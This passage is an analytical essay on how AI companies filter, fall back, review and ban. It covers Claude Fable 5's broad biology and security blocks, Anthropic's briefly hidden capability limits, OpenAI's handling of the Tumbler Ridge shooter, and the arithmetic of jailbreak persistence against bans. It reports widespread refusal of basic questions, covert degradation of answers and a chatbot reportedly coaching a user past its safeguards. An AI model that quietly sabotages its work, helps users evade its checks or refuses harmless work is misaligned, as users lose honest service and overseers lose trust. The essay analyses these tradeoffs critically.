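Falling back to a weaker model also lowers the probability of harm at which blocking is justified. In the earlier example, a wrongful block counted as a loss of 1 unit and a miss as a loss of 20, so the operator should have blocked once the probability of harm passed about 4.8%. If the weaker model's answer is nearly as good, the loss from a wrongful block might be only 0.1, and the threshold falls to about 0.5%. Fallback may also prevent less harm than refusal, because the weaker model could still give some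 dangerous help. If it prevents half as much, the threshold is about 1%. In both cases, an operator with a good fallback can reasonably filter much more broadly than one that refuses outright.

The argument fails when no fallback is available. The small model Claude Haiku 5.5 has no automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers, and no substitute is recommended for requests refused for trying to extract the model's reasoning. If the weaker model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the user still gets the refusal.

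A false alarm can also affect later answers. After a fallback, the service stores which model answered for about an hour and sends later messages in that conversation directly to that model. Anthropic does this to spare customers from paying for attempts that would probably fail again. But the student's next question, on photosynthesis, may then go to the weaker model even though nothing flagged it. Because no model declined that turn, the answer doesn't contain the usual marker, and the app has to check the model's name or the usage record to tell which model answered.

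### An agent stopped halfway

An agent works in a loop. The model writes an instruction called a tool call, such as an order to edit a file. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next one. The software can only read complete tool calls, so if a classifier stops the model partway through one, developers have to delete the fragment before another model takes over.

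That fragment does no damage because nothing has acted on it, but the earlier calls can cause trouble. Suppose an agent is renaming 700 files in a laboratory's archive and a classifier stops it after 300, perhaps because one file is named after a toxin. The archive now follows two naming schemes, and discarding the agent's text will not restore the old names. The problem may go unnoticed until someone can't find a sample, whereas a reader can usually see where an answer was cut off.

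Agents are also more likely than chats to be blocked, because a job has many steps and each one can set off a false alarm. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 200-step job has about an 18% chance of at least one.

In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on its own machines, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle. An overnight job could therefore stay idle until somebody checks on it. Anthropic also warns that the field giving the reason for stopping can contain "end_turn" on a refused turn, so developers have to check a second field or their program may mistake the refusal for a finished job.

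In a team of agents, only the agent that received the refusal moves to the weaker model, as Bricken and colleagues explain. The fallback setting doesn't carry over to calls made from inside a tool, so a helper agent may be refused unless the developer has given it a fallback of its own. Retry buttons often build their own requests and leave the setting out. A team can therefore finish a job with some parts done by a weaker model and others missing, without anyone intending it.

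Test results give some idea of how much a model's performance drops when a classifier fires. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Fable 5 and its successor scored zero on every task where a safeguard intervened. On most of the other tests, an older Claude model finished the interrupted tasks, which Anthropic thinks probably lowered the scores too. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to a weaker model on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index and included that model's answers in the score. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one with the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

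### Answers erased in front of the reader

Some consumer chatbots have shown an answer and then deleted it, as DW saw with DeepSeek's chatbot and 404 Media with Microsoft's Copilot. Deleting a dangerous recipe after showing it gives almost no protection, because a person reading at 250 words a minute needs less than three minutes to read the 662 words that DeepSeek's chatbot deleted. Deletion is somewhat more useful when a parent and child share an account, or when a user wants to send someone a link to the conversation.

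Erasing an answer after showing it also makes the suppression public. DW could report how long the deleted answer was and what it was about, so its readers could judge whether the deletion was reasonable. Emerson valued this openness in punishment after publication, although DeepSeek presumably did not want it. The openness also helps attackers, because the deleted text shows that the model can produce the answer and roughly which words trigger the filter.

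No published user study seems to isolate the effect of when a filter intervenes. A good one would keep the question and the mistaken verdict the same, and randomly assign people to an immediate refusal, an answer cut off halfway, a withdrawn answer or a delayed one. It would then measure whether they understood what had happened, tried again and came back to the service. Without such a study, the idea that people find a cut-off more annoying than an immediate refusal is a plausible guess. But a user who has read two useful paragraphs might be better off than one who got nothing.

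The available record consists of complaints, mainly from people angry enough to post. The largest recent collection concerns Claude Fable 5. Those complaints were mostly about which subjects the filter covered and whether Anthropic told users about a block, and much less about when the filter acted.

### Claude Fable 5 and the biology questions

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, the first publicly available model in Mythos, its most capable class. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

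The biology filter was extremely broad. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests related to bioweapons, but it was no longer sure that this was enough. It was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and its new models could do much more of that research. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

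Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later explained that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because the alternative was to hold it back for weeks or months while refining the classifier. Programmers and accountants got the model sooner, but biologists had their questions blocked. That seems defensible when the weaker model still answers, but it is much harder on people whose work needs the stronger one.

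Some of the blocked questions were plainly harmless. *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, gives the results of The Verge's tests at launch. Fable 5 would not describe the cell membrane or explain what mitochondria are, what causes hay fever or how asthma drugs work. It sometimes answered "What is DNA?" Opus 4.8 gave a full answer in nearly every case, so a curious reader lost little. In Vals AI's tests, Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

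Security researchers had similar complaints. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said the model rejected anything even loosely connected with security, including reading a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, found that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic and called the release super exciting, thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

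Testers found near-total blocking, which is consistent with Anthropic's overall figure of under 5% if no more than about one session in twenty touches on biology or security.

### Limits that users could not see

One safeguard differed from the others in that the model would still answer, but deliberately less effectively and without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, a document on its safety testing, described these limits. They applied to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

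Critics responded immediately. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, said it was appalling to lose access to a research tool in this underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote of "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would increase the imbalance of power by using its best model at full strength for its own research while weakening it for everyone else's.

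Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did for biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could be targeted more narrowly, which let it ship quickly "with very few false positives". When it made the safeguards visible, it warned that users might experience more false positives while it refined them.

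The reasoning for hiding a filter's action from users is sound but limited. Users who see every block can reword a request until it gets through, so the operator has to block a wider range of requests to protect the same thing. They don't get that feedback if they can't tell that the filter has acted.

However, the comparison counts mistakes without measuring how much harm each one does. A researcher who gets an open refusal can turn to another model within minutes, while one who gets a quietly weakened answer may build on it. As an invented example, suppose that a visible filter makes five times as many mistakes as a hidden one, but that each visible mistake wastes ten minutes and each hidden mistake wastes an eight-hour day. The visible filter would then waste 50 minutes for every 480 wasted by the hidden one. It would waste less time overall as long as it made fewer than 48 times as many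 mistakes.

Hidden degradation is difficult to place in the legal scheme because nothing is stopped before delivery and nobody is punished afterwards. The reader receives an altered work, believing it is the real one. In one respect this is worse than anything Maryland's film board did, because the board banned films openly. Hidden degradation also removes the usual check on false positives, since users cannot report mistakes they don't notice. Nobody outside the company could therefore have tested the claim that there were very few.

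By September, Anthropic listed this category among those with low volumes of false positives and was charging for refusals in it. The low volume may be because the refinement worked or because few people ask such questions, and the published information is consistent with both explanations.

### The suspension and the wider margin

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for vetted organisations. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

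Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often.

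If that account is right, the decision rule does little to justify the new classifier, because almost any other model would have given the same help. Anthropic's benefit was being able to sell its product again. This looks much like what Balkin calls collateral censorship. The government might answer that it could not wait to find out whether a worse technique lay behind the reported one.

According to the same announcement, Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that slightly fools the classifier reaches only material in that margin, not the dangerous material beyond it. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Many of the blocks that annoyed users therefore resulted from Anthropic's decision that the protection was worth the inconvenience.

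### What changed in August and September

On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had consulted internal and external experts, rewritten the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. The chemistry student could now ask Fable 5 about cell membranes, but a question about why a pesticide is so poisonous might well still go to Opus 5.

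Complaints had continued until then. In *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Constantin (2026) mentions users whose sessions had stopped mid-task, and an observer who joked after the update that the model still refused to explain how babies are made.

In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and also loosened the cybersecurity filter. Users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Commercial pressure probably contributed to the change. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*) that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. This fits the idea that competition reduces over-blocking more on everyday subjects than on dangerous ones, where Anthropic kept most of its restrictions.

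The company has started screening professionals themselves instead of their questions. Vetted life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with safeguards suited to their research. But in September only certain US organisations had access, so a virologist in Lyon still got the weaker model.

The loosening has not been uniform. Fable 5.1's filters are still more likely to fire than Opus 5's, according to Anthropic. Opus 5.5 then launched with stronger safeguards than earlier Opus models because it was more capable, according to the notice shown to the blogger whose metagenomics question it refused. As "weaker" models improve, some will need filters that their predecessors did not have, and developers will have to fall back to even older models.

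### What the company's figures leave out

All the percentages Anthropic published about these changes measure how often the filter fires, not how many harmful requests it now misses. In August the company wrote that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no rate from before or after the change.

Suppose the old classifier produced 1,000 biology fallbacks and the new one produces 150 on the same traffic. The published figure is an 85% reduction, whether or not the 850 requests that now get through are harmless. If they all are, the update is a pure gain. If 840 are harmless and the filter should have caught the other 10, the result depends on how bad a miss is. With the earlier weights of 20 for a miss and 1 for a wrongful block, the update is still a clear improvement, because it avoids 840 in wrongful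 blocks and adds 200 in misses. If a miss has a weight of 10,000, the update adds 100,000 in misses and is a serious mistake.

In August, the 85% figure was the fall in biology-related fallbacks of every kind. In September, Anthropic described it as the fall in how often the filters fire on *benign* requests about elementary biology and medicine. These two measures could differ considerably. If fallbacks of every kind fell by 85% and the filter still catches everything it should, then requests it should catch made up at most 15% of the launch fallbacks. The narrower measure sets no such limit. Neither description includes the absolute rates, so a user can't tell whether a harmless medical question now triggers the filter one time in ten or one time in a thousand.

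The 60% drop in cybersecurity interventions reflects both a better classifier and a change of policy. Anthropic began to allow Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier filter had blocked. If 40 of every 100 interventions under the old rules were for vulnerability searches, allowing those searches would remove 40 without making the classifier more accurate, and better accuracy would explain only the other 20. The company acknowledges that the policy change explains part of the drop but doesn't say how much. It also once calls the whole 60% a reduction in false positives, although requests that the old policy was meant to block were not false positives under that policy.

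The meaning of "false positive" differs between documents. In August, Anthropic counted harmless requests inside the safety margin as false positives. The system card for Fable 5.1 defines them as uses that the classifier is not *intended* to block, but says that the classifier will still block some harmless uses out of caution. Under that definition, a company could reduce its false positives by deliberately widening the margin.

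The evidence on attacks is better, at least for cybersecurity. Before launch, an external bounty programme ran for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. For Fable 5.1, the company commissioned tests from two outside organisations and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of its cybersecurity safeguards. But jailbreak tests measure how hard a filter is to fool, so they don't count the dangerous biology questions that the loosened filter lets through when someone asks them plainly.

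Anthropic could estimate that number. From launch, it required all traffic to its Mythos-class models to be retained for 30 days, partly to find attacks and false positives. It could run the old and new classifiers over a sample of the retained requests, pick out those only the old one flagged, and have biologists read them. The sample became less complete with Fable 5.1, because eligible business customers can now use the model without Anthropic keeping their data.

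## Review and sanctions after an answer has been delivered

An AI company that stores conversations can still review them after users have read the answers. It can take days to reach a decision and consider weeks of requests together. By then it can't keep the text from the user, so it has to act against the account or the person.

### From a stored conversation to a sanction

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out how the company handles possible violence on ChatGPT:

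1. Software scans conversations and account behaviour. The tools include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares files with fingerprints of known illegal ones.
2. A trained reviewer reads what the software flagged, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or ask for a more detailed review.
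3. If the breach is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI disables the account. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
4. Investigators assess the few cases that suggest serious harm in the real world. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police.

The user can give their side only on appeal, after the ban has taken effect, whereas a criminal court hears the defendant before passing sentence.

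Companies can also take milder measures. Anthropic may warn a user instead of suspending the account. OpenAI may alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's if its software and reviewers detect signs that the teenager is in acute distress. A company can also take no action against the user and retrain its classifiers on misclassified conversations.

A dismissed flag affects the user only through some loss of privacy. A novelist writing a shooting scene never learns that a reviewer read it, whereas a real-time filter would have cut the chapter off. The scan can therefore use a much lower threshold than a filter. If lowering the threshold catches ten more dangerous users but adds 1,000 false alarms, a filter would block 1,000 harmless answers. With review after delivery, users would still get those answers, and checking the false alarms at five minutes each would take a reviewer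 about 83 hours.

### What an account shows that one exchange cannot

Weak clues add up quickly. Suppose that one in 100,000 people who ask about restricted pesticides wants to poison somebody, and that each request in a series is twice as likely to come from a poisoner as from anyone else. After $n$ requests, the odds that the user is a poisoner are roughly

$$\frac{2^n}{100{,}000}$$

After one request, the odds are 1 to 50,000, too low to justify action by a filter. After ten they are about 1 to 98, and after twenty about 10 to 1, even though no single request was more suspicious than the first. This calculation again uses Wald's likelihood ratio, but applies it to an account instead of an answer.

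The calculation assumes that the clues are independent, which is often wrong. A toxicologist who asks one question about nerve enzymes will probably ask nineteen more, so the twentieth adds little evidence. Software that only totals the clues would ban the toxicologist, so the reviewer has to judge whether the pattern has an innocent explanation.

OpenAI's February 2026 misuse report shows what a wider view can reveal. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the model refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations. Editing a status report is ordinary office work, so a filter would probably not have stopped it. OpenAI learned far more about the operation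 from those requests than from the one ChatGPT refused.

Fraud can look just as ordinary when each message is read alone. Sophia (2026), reporting for Reuters, describes a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service. The scam targeted Indonesian men and probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. Other accounts posed as law firms and approached fraud victims. An advertisement for a dating service reads the same whether or not the service is real, so a classifier given only the advertisement has almost no evidence of fraud.

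The longer an operation runs before anyone notices it, the more people it can harm. If the dating scam had 300 victims a month, finding it after one month instead of six would have spared 1,500 people. The published cases include only operations that the company found and chose to describe, so readers can't use them to estimate what share it misses.

Reviewing a whole account can still miss related activity elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that groups misusing AI combine it with websites and social media accounts, and may use different AI models at different stages. If a poisoner splits twenty requests between two companies, asking one about the chemistry and the other about suppliers, neither company can review the full series.

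### Millions of bans and few published errors

Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

That is about 63,000 bans a day. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, Anthropic would need more than 650 people working eight-hour days, weekends included. Software presumably makes most of the decisions, so probably only the serious cases get time for deliberation, which is one of the main advantages of acting later.

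Anthropic does not publish an error rate for its bans, so it can only be estimated very roughly from the appeals, about 11% of which succeeded. If everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, 42,000 bans were wrong, or 0.4%. If the bans that weren't appealed were wrong just as often as those that were, the total is about 1.2 million. The truth is probably much nearer the low figure, since spammers with thousands of accounts have little reason to appeal. But some innocent users give up without appealing, and reviewers can wrongly reject an appeal. The hub also doesn't break down the bans by reason. They include bans for breaching the rules on which countries Anthropic serves, so outsiders can't tell how many involved dangerous requests.

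OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page covers the same six months but gives no total for bans or for cases the company referred to the police. Its European filings contain more, including data on complaints. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions, so the suspension figures can include people who kept their access. Anthropic's European report covers only some features of Claude.ai.

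The most reliable figures are for images of child abuse. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases, and 84% of them came from hash matching. Only 193 involved matters such as grooming, trafficking or imminent risk to a child, which require someone to interpret what the user meant. As with copyright filters, automatic detection is easiest when the company has a reference file for comparison.

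Companies can also learn about misses from user reports, if they read them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested this in September 2025 with an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin, whose conversations with ChatGPT covered self-harm and eating disorders. Nearly all of the group's reports of harmful content went unanswered, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. This was a small test by a critic of the company. Still, a reporting form is one of the cheapest ways to find answers that the classifiers should have stopped.

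### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar from ChatGPT eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, in northern British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Van Rootselaar, who was 18 at the time of the attack, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself.

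In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged her account. Mother Jones (2026) describes extensive activity involving scenarios of gun violence. Owen and Hayes say in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that the system flagged her conversations several times that month.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff then reviewed the account to decide whether it broke the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They banned it, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral at the time. According to Mother Jones, a group of employees had debated contacting the police before company leaders decided that the case did not meet the requirement.

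In September, people present at the school filed thirty complaints, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). They allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the public relations team, under Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the decision.

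After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. It then gave the details to the police.

In O'Leary's letter, OpenAI said that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will refer the case. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the June 2025 account. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated scans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

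O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had started revising its criteria with experts "several months ago", before the shooting. She did not mention any effort to re-examine accounts handled under the old criteria. A filter screens an answer only once, but a company that still has the record can review it again whenever its rules improve. OpenAI may have missed a chance to do this with those earlier accounts.

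The checks on individual answers may have failed as well. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises later reports in Mother Jones, which quoted unnamed sources. According to these reports, ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and advised her on improving an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. If they are accurate, a classifier reading the answers had grounds to block some of them long before there was any question of calling the police.

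Nobody knows whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. It is also hard to judge a reporting threshold from a single disaster, because the public hears about missed cases that end in a shooting but not about the many users who wrote something alarming and then did nothing.

Looser criteria will produce more wrongful referrals. A chatbot might have 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. If reviewers recognise eight of the ten and wrongly refer one innocent user in 100,000, the police receive about 1,000 innocent names along with the eight. If the police visited everyone referred, they would make about 125 unnecessary visits for each planned attack they discovered. That may be worthwhile, but each of those visits would send officers to an innocent person's home over something typed to a chatbot. Even a correct referral may not prevent the attack.

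The company's incentives have changed too. Before the September complaints, people had filed more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. A company can now expect to pay heavily if it fails to make a necessary referral, while a mistaken referral mostly harms the user. The same imbalance also leads companies to over-block.

Outsiders have few ways to check for either kind of mistake. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for its policies and the details of Van Rootselaar's interactions, and in September ordered the company to produce them. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI challenged the order in court. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these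 safety systems are the ones who profit from them. He wants the law to require companies to report violent threats.

### How much a ban adds to a filter

A ban only blocks later answers, so it is quite useful against a weapons project that needs dozens of them, but does almost nothing about a single slur.

It also changes the odds for someone who keeps attacking a filter. Suppose each attempt gets through with probability $m$, and each blocked attempt leads to a ban with probability $d$. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

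$$\frac{m}{m + (1-m)d}$$

With no bans, a persistent attacker eventually gets through. Bans cut the chance of success to about 17% if $m$ is 1% and $d$ is 5%. But an attacker who returns under a new name has another 17% chance, and after four accounts the chance of at least one success is just over half. Detecting returning users, which failed in the Tumbler Ridge case, therefore matters about as much as detecting the original misuse.

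Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 depend on this combination. In biology and chemistry, classifiers send flagged requests to a weaker model, and the company keeps the traffic for later review. Anthropic wrote at launch that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. OpenAI has a similar second line of defence, blocking individual users over suspicious chemical activity.

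Review and sanctions work only if the review is finished before the harm is done. A weapons project may take months, which leaves plenty of time. But an AI agent can break into a computer system and steal files in an afternoon, and a ban the next morning will not recover them.

### What it costs to keep the conversations

Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule for Mythos-class models because nobody can review a conversation that the company has already deleted. At launch the rule covered even business traffic and traffic that reached the models through other companies' platforms. Anthropic said it would log every time an employee looked at the data, delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and use it only for safety, not to train new Claude models.

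The thirty-day retention period is a compromise that a patient attacker can exploit. If the poisoner asks one question every five weeks, the company never has more than one on file, unless it found an earlier question suspicious enough to keep. For the business customers whom Anthropic now exempts from retention, enforcement depends almost entirely on the real-time classifiers.

Governments can also obtain stored conversations. In the first half of 2026, they made 146 requests to OpenAI for the content of conversations, 620 for other data about users, and 28 in emergencies. OpenAI's policy is to disclose data only if the request is legally valid or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but a government can get a conversation from the company only if the company has kept it.

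Litigation can make a user's conversations with a chatbot public. On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered that Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT be released on 8 December. OpenAI had wanted them all sealed, but the judge found no compelling reason to do so. She made an exception for exchanges about weapons and explosives, which the victims' lawyers themselves had asked her to withhold. This applies the old exception for irreparable harm to answers that had already reached one reader, since the court could still keep the dangerous parts from everyone else.

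### Whether being watched deters more than being blocked

A visible block shows users roughly where the line is, and they usually lose one answer. Review behind the scenes gives no such signal, so users may learn that a question was unacceptable only when they lose their account or the police call. People who can't see a boundary stay well clear of it, as Mayton argued about vague laws. OpenAI's more flexible referral criteria may be sensible, but they make this boundary harder to see.

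The people most likely to hold back may have little to hide. For example, someone who is frightened by their own violent thoughts and has no intention of acting on them may say nothing for fear of a referral. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to calm such conversations and point the user towards help, but it can't do so if the user stays silent. In the rare case where the danger is real, the warning sign is also lost.

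Surveillance deters only people who know about it, and many users never read a privacy policy. A filter affects users even if they don't know it exists. At its launch, Fable 5 passed most biology questions to a weaker model, whether or not the biologists asking them worried about being monitored. For school science and ordinary research, a broad filter almost certainly hinders more harmless use than the remote prospect of a ban does. The opposite could easily be true for confessions, violent fiction and politics, because those users have more to fear from a stranger reading the conversation than from a refusal.

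The size of the deterrent effect is still a guess, though companies could measure part of it. OpenAI could check whether conversations about violent thoughts became rarer in the weeks after news of the banned Tumbler Ridge account broke in February 2026, and whether they fell more in Canada than elsewhere. A drop would not show who had stopped having these conversations, and some of them might be people the police ought to talk to. If harmless conversations about violence also became rarer, that would be the first direct evidence that fear of review silences people whom no filter would have blocked.
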